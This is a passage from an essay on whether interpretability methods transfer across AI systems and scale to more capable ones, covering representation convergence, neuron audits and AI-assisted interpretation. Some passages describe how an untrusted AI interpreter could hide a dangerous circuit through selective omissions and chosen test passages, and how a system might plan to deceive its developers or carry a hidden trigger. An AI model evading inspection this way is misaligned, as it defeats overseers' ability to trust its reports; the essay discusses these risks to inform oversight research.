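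Two networks of the same kind kept much more of their agreement in the larger collections. In another test, six language models from different families read descriptions of pictures within a single category, such as one breed of dog. They ranked the descriptions by similarity in almost the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, which is encouraging for transfer between language models. Longer captions improved agreement between pictures and text only up to 100 to 250 words, where it was still well below the agreement between two image networks.

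The evidence is weakest for the part of the hypothesis that matters most for AGI, that models converge as they become more capable. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, including recent ones. When they ranked the models by tests of knowledge and reasoning, the newer models did not follow the earlier trend, and their agreement with image networks levelled off. The old trend line predicted this agreement worse than guessing the average would have. The trend partly continued when the models were ranked by two older tests of language prediction and common sense.

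Other researchers have since questioned the critics' measures. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) joined all the items into one tree using the shortest possible links. They found that image networks and language models increasingly share these links, though the links' lengths differ, and took this as evidence that agreement goes beyond close neighbours. But in *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the older measure.

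Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for size can hide a real trend. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. Much of the change came from correcting the best match over all layers, and at a fixed layer the trend did not reverse. They also point out that finding the ten nearest items among 15 million is a far stricter test than finding them among a thousand, which accounts for at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues reported. Koepke and colleagues had already found that overlap stays steady if the number of neighbours grows with the collection, but they also argued that two networks with the same representation would agree at every level of detail.

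These studies disagree more about what counts as the same than about the numbers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the hypothesis until its supporters specify this, and Trott faced the same problem with circuits. Coarse agreement between networks wouldn't be enough for safety. A plan to help someone and a plan to look helpful involve the same people, the same task and many of the same words, and two networks could agree on all of these but still differ in how they represent the intention.

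### Moving a concept from one network to another

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested similarity more directly, by moving a concept between networks and checking whether it still worked. For each word, they calculated the direction of change in a layer's activity that would most increase a model's tendency to produce that word. Each model has its own set of these directions. They then looked for a rotation that lines up one model's directions with another's. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can align the two sets only if they already have nearly the same shape.

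They fitted one such rotation on 1,446 words, which did not include "elephant" or "dog". They then took the difference between the representations of those two words in a version of Llama trained only on text, and rotated it. They added the result to the activity of Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both pictures and text, while it processed a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL then identified the animal as an elephant.

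Qwen3-VL had learned from pictures paired with text, which might explain the match, so Murphy and Brostow also tested 19 image classifiers that had never seen text. A rotated word direction still raised the right object's score above almost all the others. Rotating directions from a classifier to a language model also worked. Between language models, a rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map, which can stretch directions as well as turn them.

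This is the strongest evidence here that findings can transfer across subject matter. It also suggests that someone who had mapped the directions in one model might be able to carry them to another by matching a modest list of words, without finding each direction again. The result is limited as evidence about very different systems, though. The classifiers hadn't read any text, but people had sorted their training pictures into a thousand named categories, so both kinds of model were trained on data that contained human concepts. Agreement between language models grew with size up to about a billion weights and then levelled off, much as Koepke and colleagues found with a different measure. Knowing which direction means "elephant" also doesn't explain how either network recognises one.

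### High scores from networks that have learned nothing

Researchers who can't transfer findings to a new system can still run their tools on it. The tools nearly always produce a result, but it is hard to know whether the result means anything. Heap and colleagues tested this by applying sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. These networks are untrained and can't predict text, so any features the autoencoders find in them were not learned.

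They used four versions of each Pythia model, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights: the trained model, the same model before any training, and two in which they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of a similar overall size. One of these last two kept the trained table that turns words into numbers. As a check on the procedure, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every word, so that a repeated word got different noise each time.

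An autoencoder finds too many features for people to examine, so researchers usually have a language model do it. The language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes an explanation, such as "words about cooking". It then reads passages with certain words marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on the marked words. If its judgements are accurate, the feature gets a high interpretability score. Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each autoencoder this way.

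In the largest model, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained one. Features from the noise test scored close to chance, so the procedure can give low scores. In the smallest models, the random networks scored worse than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The score is therefore least able to distinguish trained networks from random ones in the larger models, which are closer to those people most want to understand. Several other common measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the activity, had similar problems.

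Much of the structure probably comes from the text. A rare word such as "serendipitous" enters a random network as the same list of numbers each time. The random layers scramble that list the same way every time, so an autoencoder can learn to recognise the result. A language model can then correctly explain the feature as "the word *serendipitous*", but this describes the input rather than anything the network has worked out.

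Trained and random networks did differ on one measure. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to increasingly varied sets of words, as they would if the network were building up abstract concepts. In the random networks, features responded to only one or a few words at every layer. Sparse autoencoders can therefore find things a network has learned, but the usual average scores don't show whether they have. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely make the same comparison with a random network and measure how abstract the features are.

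The features that matched best between Pythia and Mamba were mostly those for single words, which random networks also produce. Both models were trained on the same text, divided into the same words and word fragments, so some of the similarity may have come from the text rather than from what the networks learned to do with it. Comparing an untrained Pythia with an untrained Mamba would show how much. The induction circuit is better evidence, because researchers changed a working model's prediction by altering particular parts of it, and an untrained network makes no useful prediction to change.

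Even on a trained network, each of these tools provides only limited information. Steering shows that changing the network's activity changes its behaviour, but not how the network normally produces that behaviour. A probe shows that information is present, though the network may never use it. The tuned lens shows when a prediction forms, but not why. Mechanistic understanding requires more. To test for it, researchers can write down what they expect altering a part to do, then alter it and check. They can do this in much the same way on an unfamiliar system as on a familiar one. The test takes far more work than running the tools, and it is easy to skip when their output looks convincing.

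### How much dissimilarity researchers have tested

The scores from Wang and colleagues fall from 0.81 for the same model to 0.76 for a new random start and 0.74 for a new architecture, which is close to a small decay curve. This slow decline counts against steep transfer decay over this range. But the scores measure how well features match, not how long people take to understand a model, so we can't use them to distinguish strong decay from weak. None of these studies timed researchers working on more and less familiar systems.

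The evidence also covers a narrow range. Both models had fewer than 200 million weights, about a thousandth the size of GPT-3, which is itself years old. The largest recurrent network that Paulo and colleagues studied had 7 billion weights. They left out Striped Hyena, a hybrid that combines attention with other mechanisms, because it didn't fit their definition of a recurrent network. Neither 2024 study covers diffusion language models, which refine many words of a passage together instead of writing one word after another, or models that reason in their hidden activity instead of in text. These would be harder tests, because the tuned lens assumes that there is a next word to predict, and people would need better tools to follow reasoning that never appears in text.

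Training methods vary even less. Nearly all of these networks learned by gradient descent from text or pictures that people made, so the comparisons rarely remove the most likely causes of similarity. Reinforcement learning has changed the best language models a great deal since 2024, but none of these experiments checked whether a circuit survived that stage of training. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that researchers have barely begun to study convergence in networks that predict the effects of actions. Those networks are closer than image classifiers to the planners that Ruthenis worries about.

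*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) leaves open whether methods transfer and whether conclusions do, and newer work has not answered either question outside a small group of closely related systems. Within that group, a researcher who moves to a new language model can expect familiar tools to run, simple features to reappear and some circuits to have a familiar structure. No comparable test exists for an AGI with a different architecture and a different kind of training.

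## Does the effort rise faster than the size of the system?

Rohin Shah predicted in 2020 how the effort of understanding a network would grow with its size, which the transfer experiments did not measure. He was responding to Daniel Filan's plan to inspect AI systems before their release. Shah expected the effort to grow in proportion to size at best, and only if the network divides neatly into modules, parts that people can study one at a time. He thought faster growth more likely, because he did not expect modules to be easy to recognise even where they exist. If the effort did grow faster, understanding would take up a larger share of the cost of each new system.

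### The price of one image classifier

Shah first supposed that a system people understand might cost 100 times as much as one they don't, and he called that prohibitive. Filan agreed that 100 was probably too much. But if the figure came from OpenAI's long study of an image classifier, he thought it too high, since later studies could reuse what that one had learned. Shah answered that he had pulled the number "out of nowhere", and that an estimate from real work would be far worse. Training a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost about $50. Researchers had spent perhaps ten years of labour on understanding one, at about $250,000 a year:

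10 × $250,000 = $2,500,000

$2,500,000 / $50 = 50,000

He then went through the corrections that would lower this ratio. Counting the salaries of the people who train the network would at most halve it, as would counting the trial runs developers need to find good settings. Counting the cost of collecting data might reduce it by a factor of ten. All three together leave a ratio of about 1,250, still well above the level both men thought too expensive.

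The $2.5 million also paid for inventing the methods, which won't have to be done again. But the work produced only a partial account of the classifier, and Shah expected most other networks to be harder.

### Why the growth rate matters more

Filan's better argument was that training costs rise faster than size too. Each training step takes longer in a larger network, and a larger network probably needs more steps. To estimate the rate, he used scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. They showed a language model's error falling in proportion to C^−0.05 as the training cost C grew, and to N^−0.08 as the number of weights N grew. If the two formulas describe the same improvement, which Filan said was not at all obvious, then

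C^0.05 = N^0.08, so C = N^1.6

A network with ten times as many weights would cost about 40 times as much to train. The effort of understanding it could therefore grow somewhat faster than its size, though not exponentially, without becoming a larger share of the total. Shah found the estimate reasonable. He accepted that understanding might even become a smaller share of the total as networks grow, but he doubted it would.

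In general, if training costs grow as N^b and the effort of understanding grows as N^a, the ratio between them grows as N^(a − b). Suppose that b is 2, which is about right if developers lengthen the training text in proportion to the network's size. Starting from Shah's figures, the ratio falls if effort grows in proportion to size (a = 1) and rises if it grows as the cube (a = 3):

| Size | Training | Understanding, a = 1 | Ratio | Understanding, a = 3 | Ratio |
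|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $2.5 million | 50,000 | $2.5 million | 50,000 |
| 10 | $5,000 | $25 million | 5,000 | $2.5 billion | 500,000 |
| 100 | $500,000 | $250 million | 500 | $2.5 trillion | 5 million |
| 1,000 | $50 million | $2.5 billion | 50 | $2,500 trillion | 50 million |

So the starting ratio alone doesn't determine whether the effort stays manageable as systems grow. Even in the favourable case, the work on the largest network would cost $2.5 billion, which someone would have to be willing to fund.

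Whether this growth amounts to strong decay depends on what counts as one step of dissimilarity. If a step is a doubling of size, effort that grows in proportion to size doubles at every step, which fits the definition of strong decay. But training budgets also multiply at every step, so it is more useful to compare how fast effort and budgets grow. Filan admitted that one could imagine a worse case, in which no method could extract the necessary information from a typical network in polynomial time (with work that grows only as some fixed power of the network's size).

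### Superposition and the tangled network

For several years, most researchers thought networks were so laborious to read because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several distinct concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* counts a neuron as polysemantic only if changing its activity also changes the model's behaviour for each of those concepts. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one neuron in an image classifier that responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

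The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. Suppose that a network has two neurons and needs three concepts. It can assign them three directions, spaced evenly around a circle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To measure how strongly a concept is present, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in that concept's pattern and adds up the results. When only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. If the layer discards negative values, the result is exactly right. When A and B are both present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and each registers at only half strength. This works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together, which pushes the network to combine unrelated concepts. The first neuron's activity changes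 for all three concepts.

If networks work this way, people have to untangle them before studying them, usually by training a sparse autoencoder. That adds a large and uncertain step. Astral Codex Ten reports that teams who mapped the same model with sparse autoencoders got different results, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

### Recursive generalization

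In October 2026, Cammarata argued that the step is mostly unnecessary. He thinks what looked like arbitrary packing was mostly what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and then extends to related ones. His example is a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The combination looks strange in the finished neuron, but each extension made sense when it happened. These patterns are grouped because they are related and the network can treat them alike, not because they don't interfere, which is why superposition groups unrelated things.

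He also reinterprets the neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which both have a pointed, V-shaped outline. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. The revision weakens the example a little, because "V shapes" is then a theme rather than a full description of what the neuron detects.

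Themes are also easy to find after the fact. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. People who think in ordinary categories could miss a real regularity like this one, but a determined person could also find a unifying story for almost any list. Researchers can tell the two apart by using the story to predict what else will activate the neuron.

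Cammarata reexamined the original example of superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. Researchers had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination. Cammarata reports that none of them do, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This removes a well-known piece of evidence for the superposition hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere, such as in attention.

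### What the percentages measure

Cammarata's 2023 figure for GPT-2 XL, 1.7% of neurons, came from the most generous measure that his automated project at OpenAI used. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the explanations closely matched the real activity, with a correlation of at least 0.8, for only a little over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the network. He now finds one main meaning for about 70% of the neurons he sampled in GPT-2 XL. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much larger and newer model, the figure is about 90%, with another 7% that have two related jobs and 2 to 4% that he does not yet understand. The Qwen3-32B figures count "poles", because a neuron's activity can be positive or negative and each direction can have its own job. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

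The network, the tools and the standard all changed between the 1.7% result and the 90% result. In 2023, a neuron counted only if a written explanation predicted its activity well. In the new audits, it counts if its responses have one main theme, which is an easier standard to meet. Cammarata acknowledges that the result depends on where he sets the threshold for weak responses and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture".

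The GPT-2 XL figures are the most useful for judging intrinsic difficulty, because the network did not change between 2023 and 2026. Cammarata's recent sample of 500 neurons has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance explains very little of the rise. The rise came from some mixture of better tools and looser standards, so the low 2023 figure was a poor measure of how hard the network was to understand.

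A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the neurons more strictly in a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each word or word fragment to only a few of them. When the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of the activity in those experts and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic, with more than one important role.

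Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a compatible result when they looked at what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Together, these studies make a good case that single neurons in present language models are much more readable than people believed in 2023, but Shah's estimate of the effort was for whole networks.

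### Two reasons why size might help

Cammarata thinks larger networks need not be harder to understand, partly because their neurons are more specialised. A small image classifier might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one might have separate neurons for particular cars, which are easier to recognise. He also trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. He calls the improved version the first substantial network he feels he mostly understands. Shah put the cost of studying the original InceptionV1 at $2.5 million.

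Narrower neurons are each easier to describe, but there are more of them, so effort would still grow with the number of neurons if the time per neuron stayed constant. His second reason is that the time per neuron should fall, because each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons could be doing, much as each answer in a crossword supplies letters for the next. If, for example, the time for the *n*th neuron were proportional to 1/√n, the hundredth neuron would take a tenth as long as the first. The total time would then grow only as the square root of the number of neurons, so a network with 100 times as many neurons would take about ten times as long.

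That rate is invented, and the actual one could be much less favourable. Explaining neurons also differs from solving a crossword, which has an answer key and clues that don't depend on the solver's guesses. A wrong explanation of one neuron could mislead people about all its neighbours. Researchers could test the claim by recording how long each explanation takes and checking whether later explanations predict activity better than earlier ones.

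More direct evidence on size comes from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a study of 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. It adopted the 2.9% limit from the companion paper and measured how many neurons each model must keep active for each word or fragment to stay within it. In every family of ordinary, non-expert models, the share of neurons fell with size, while the number rose:

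| Family | Weights | Neurons needed | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

inneratom-ai present this as a challenge to Cammarata, and it does show that a larger model uses more parts at a time. On the question Shah and Filan disputed, though, the numbers are fairly encouraging. The largest Gemma 3 model has 100 times as many weights as the smallest but needs only about 20 times as many neurons. In all four families, the number of neurons grows more slowly than the number of weights. If the work of following a model's response to one word were proportional to the neurons involved, it would grow more slowly than size, and much more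 slowly than training costs.

The study also casts doubt on the companion paper's measurements. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts words before they reach an expert. When the researchers grouped the same words with a simple clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The researchers have not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the word.

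### Parts and combinations

Nanda's main objection is that understanding neurons one by one does not guarantee a complete picture. In a deliberately absurd example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Chris Olah raised the same difficulty earlier in a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, asking how people could get from understandable pieces of a very large model to an understanding of the whole.

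The number of combinations of neurons grows faster than the number of neurons. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the number of neurons needed for one word grows about 20-fold, so the number of pairs among them grows about 420-fold and the number of groups of three about 8,600-fold. Training compute would grow about 1,600-fold by Filan's formula, or 10,000-fold if it rises as the square of model size. The work of checking every pair would therefore grow more slowly than training compute, but the work of checking every group of three would do so only under the second estimate. Checking every larger group would soon become infeasible.

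If most combinations of parts did nothing, nobody would need to check them all. In a modular network, each part interacts strongly with only a few others, so doubling the network roughly doubles the number of interactions that matter. This is why Shah made his favourable case depend on modules, and why Filan was working on ways to train networks that have them. But another participant in their discussion quoted Wei Dai, who thought that a human-level system trained only for ability would have so many modules, with so many interactions, that no team could understand it.

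The evidence suggests that an ordinary fact is spread across many neurons, but that someone who read them individually would have a fair idea of what the group was doing. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. Cammarata's crossword argument also relies on neurons being related in this way, because a neuron's neighbours can help explain it only if they have something to do with it. Nanda worries about groups whose joint effect is not apparent from their members, and a study of ordinary facts is unlikely to find those.

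Neurons are also only one part of a transformer. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, considers neurons fairly tractable already but expects attention to need a different tool. Attention determines which earlier words affect the current one, so people could know exactly what every neuron represents and still not know why the model used one piece of information instead of another.

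### AI systems as interpreters

Shah assumed that people would do the work, but AI agents now do much of it. From the figures above, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. If a person needed an hour for each, the job would cost about $170 million at Shah's rate of $250,000 a year. If an agent could do it for 50 cents a neuron (an invented price), the job would cost about $670,000.

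Cheap labour reduces the cost of examining each piece, but it doesn't change how fast the number of pieces grows with the size of the system. The same model has nearly 900 billion pairs of neurons, and examining each pair for 50 cents would cost over $400 billion. An AI interpreter would help far more if it could identify the combinations that matter and skip the rest.

An experiment at MIT suggests that an AI system can sometimes find the relevant weights in a network without anyone first explaining the rest. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* reports that researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the raw weights of other networks. Astra identified which computer game one network had learned to play. It also found out why Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, kept repeating its reasoning and failing to finish its answers. By changing roughly 130,000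 of the model's 800 million weights (0.016%), Astra raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% without retraining. The gain came mostly from removing the fault, not from teaching the model new mathematics.

Such a success could depend partly on memory, since a language model may have read about similar networks. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) addresses this with a prompt that includes the weights of a small image classifier but not the meanings of its outputs. The language model has to work those out from the weights.

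### Checking the explanations

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. First, a second model used a description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. They then disabled the neuron and substituted activity simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. Finally, agents used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments.

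The first test is the easiest, because random text is usually easy to tell apart from text on the subject a neuron responds to most. Heap and colleagues found that features from untrained networks can also get high scores on a similar task. The simulation is more demanding because it requires predicting the right activity at each word, though it covers only cases where the neuron is strongly active. Writing new text is a good test of whether a description captures what drives the neuron, but it can't show what else might drive it.

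Rare responses are the hardest to catch. The companion paper includes a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes. If a neuron had a second role in one passage out of a million, a random sample of 10,000 passages would miss it 99% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about three million passages. The trigger would be rarer still in Filan's imagined system, which behaves well until its input contains the factors of a particular number. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) therefore recommends that researchers test the descriptions on unusual material, such as gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post also proposes a sensible minimum standard, that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

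An accurate description of when a neuron fires can also leave out what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in a version of Llama that adds the name "John" to the output for two unrelated facts, the name of the password cracker John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't include the name.

### Why the interpreter has to be trustworthy

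Filan wanted the method of inspection to be an algorithm that people already trust. He ruled out using a machine-learning system unless people had first made it transparent and verified it. This matters because if developers rely on one AI to check whether another is dangerous, a flaw in the first can cause it to miss the danger in the second, and two systems with similar training may well share the flaw.

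Some of the work can be done by an AI that people don't trust. The AI can propose that a neuron detects Colorado, and an ordinary program can then record when the neuron fires. If the proposal is false, the recorded activity will contradict it. But this check catches false statements much better than omissions. An AI that wanted to hide a dangerous circuit could describe a million neurons accurately and leave out the few combinations that mattered. If it also chose the test passages, nothing in the results would look wrong. Filan's filter works only if there are no such omissions, because its users need to know that a system contains nothing disastrous.

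His exception for verified systems allows people to work in stages. They could understand a small system thoroughly by trusted means, use it to help verify a larger one, and continue upward. If effort grows in proportion to size and each system is ten times as large as the one before, all the earlier systems together add only about a ninth to the effort required for the last. But the stages have to happen in order, and at each stage the verified system must be capable enough to explain one ten times its size.

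## Can people follow a system whose concepts go beyond their own?

Estimates of effort based on the number of neurons assume that people can recognise what each neuron responds to. A system more capable than people may use concepts that nobody has, and each part could then take much longer to understand.

### Olah's curve

Chris Olah thinks networks become easier to read as they approach human ability and harder again once they pass it. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, graphed this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). The curve starts high, with very simple models that anyone can read, such as linear regression, which predicts a quantity by adding up weighted inputs. The weights show how much each input matters. Readability then falls because somewhat larger models lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused versions of them. With more capacity,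 the concepts become crisper and more like those people use. Olah found InceptionV1 more readable than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker image classifier. He expected this trend to continue until about human level, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

On the rising part of the curve, systems become easier to understand as they become more capable, which contradicts the idea that understanding only decays. The fall at the end represents the claim that systems eventually become intrinsically harder to understand. But the curve is a hypothesis with no measured scale, so it doesn't show how steep the fall would be.

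A reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play go better than any person, would be on the curve. Olah replied that he could only speculate, but it must have concepts human players lack. He hoped people could understand them with effort, just as he had learned a lot about telling dogs apart by studying image classifiers. He expected systems further along the curve to have concepts that are extremely useful to anyone who masters them but take more and more effort to learn. Hubinger thought the fall in understanding might happen only if people work unaided, and that people with AI assistance might keep up, though they would need to trust the assistant.

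Filan's review of the post was more doubtful. The evidence that stronger networks have more human concepts came from image classifiers, and he didn't think it was strong. The concepts looked close to human ones, but he thought people couldn't reason about them confidently without knowing how the networks built them. When researchers search widely enough for the image that most activates a neuron, they also get bizarre pictures that don't look like anything, which suggested to Filan that nobody really knew what the neurons represented.

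He added that a familiar concept may still be hard to find. People understand one another's concepts easily, but neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. This shows that human-like concepts are not enough to make a system readable. But the comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty for AI, because researchers can record and change every number in a network. Recent audits have also found a recognisable theme in most of the neurons they sampled from language models.

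Another problem is that the curve puts all systems on one line from weak to strong. A system as capable as a person needs concepts about as useful as a person's, but they could be quite different. A system could also be far ahead of people in one subject and behind them in another. There might then be no stage at which most of its concepts are familiar to people, unless something pushes very different systems toward the same concepts.

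### Does the world favour certain concepts?

In an interview with Filan, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth explains his natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the structure of the world will lead many different kinds of mind to roughly the same concepts, and that these are mostly the ones people already use. Wentworth thinks these concepts come from information that remains relevant far from its source.

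A gear, for example, contains an enormous number of jiggling atoms. The jiggling has no noticeable effect at the other end of the gearbox, but the gear's speed does. Anyone who wants to predict or control the other end therefore needs to know the speed and can ignore almost everything else. Wentworth has proved a general version of this for worlds like ours, in which things directly affect only what is near them. Over long distances, the only information that survives is what each step along the way preserves almost perfectly.

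*Natural Latents* (2025), a later paper by Wentworth and David Lorell, gives conditions under which one mind's concept is sure to have a translation into another's. Suppose that X is the detailed state of the water on the left side of a pan, Y is the state on the right, and T is the temperature. Roughly, T meets the conditions if

P(X, Y | T) = P(X | T) · P(Y | T)

and if someone could work out T from either side alone. The equation means that once we know the temperature, the details on the left tell us nothing more about the right. The paper proves that conditions of this kind are both necessary and sufficient for the guarantee. But it guarantees only that a translation exists, and people still have to work out which part of a network corresponds to which concept. Filan's point about familiar concepts that are hard to find therefore stands.

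As evidence for the hypothesis, Wentworth points out that babies can learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. For pictures of a million bits each, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for which ones show an apple, and ruling out the wrong ones by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 examples. Babies must therefore begin with strong expectations about what could be a concept. This is good evidence that people share such expectations, but they may share them because they have the same kind of brain. Filan mentioned a finding that neural networks can memorise images made of random pixels with random labels, but take longer to do so than to learn real images.

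Wentworth accepted in 2022 that his mathematics did not yet deal explicitly with minds. He also pointed out that a system could perform perfectly while encrypting all its information on the way in and decrypting it on the way out, so that nothing in between was readable. Good performance alone therefore doesn't force a system to use natural concepts. He expects training to add pressure towards them, as it may favour solutions that still work after small changes to the weights or the data. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis makes a similar prediction about networks, but the evidence is mixed.

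### Trees and betrayal

The hypothesis is most convincing for concepts such as "tree". Trees resemble one another in shape, material and DNA, whether or not anyone has named them. Visitors from another planet who paid attention to the Earth's surface would probably notice the pattern. Learning more about trees doesn't necessarily replace the concept either, since people kept it after discovering that wood is made of cells.

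*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* applies Olah's curve to different kinds of concept and reaches the same conclusion about everyday objects. There may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use, so a more advanced system would have no reason to drop them. The essay predicts the opposite for theories in physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own concepts with better ones. A modern physicist with a bag of electronics in the year 500 would struggle to explain how they worked, and a very advanced AI might struggle in the same way to explain its concepts to us.

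"Betrayal" is harder to classify. A kiss, a signature and a silence have nothing physical in common, but each can be a betrayal if one person trusted another and was let down. The concept depends on how human minds work, so a system that only designs proteins might never need it. But a system that deals with people has to predict how they will react when someone breaks their trust, and betrayal appears throughout a language model's training text. People are part of the world, so for such a system "betrayal" might be nearly as natural a concept as "tree".

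This is only partly reassuring, because the system might not apply the concept of betrayal to its own plans. It could represent a plan to deceive its developers simply as the quickest way to get a result. Someone who located the concept in the network and saw that it was inactive during planning would wrongly conclude that the system was not planning to deceive anyone. But if the plan required hiding something from people, the system would have to predict what they would notice and resent, and the concept might well be active while it did so.

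People sometimes struggle with one another's concepts too. Some traditional Pacific navigators imagine an island off to one side of their route and track its position against the stars as they travel. Western anthropologists found this very hard to understand, and some took the island for an emergency harbour, although it may not exist. Others eventually worked out the method, which fits Olah's guess that unfamiliar concepts take more effort but remain learnable. But they could question the navigators, and already had a great deal in common with them.

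### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess programs have been stronger than people for decades, so chess offers a direct test. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game only by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could still read many human chess concepts from the program's internal activity. This is better evidence of convergence than the comparisons of image and language models, because those networks learned from data full of human concepts. But people and AlphaZero were solving the same small problem with fixed rules, which makes agreement much more likely than in open-ended work.

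Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers took a continuation it preferred and one it rated worse, and recorded the network's activity after each move. They then searched for a pattern v, using as few of the network's numbers as they could, that satisfied

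v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the activity in the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ is the activity in the worse one. The product measures how strongly the pattern is present, so v is a candidate for the idea behind the plan. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, which means the stronger one would score about 61% against the other.

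The researchers next tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each candidate concept from example positions. The weaker version had to understand chess but choose the same move as the full program in fewer than 20% of the positions, and this requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not express those concepts consistently better than human games did. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would be left.

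Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles and attempted new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
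| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

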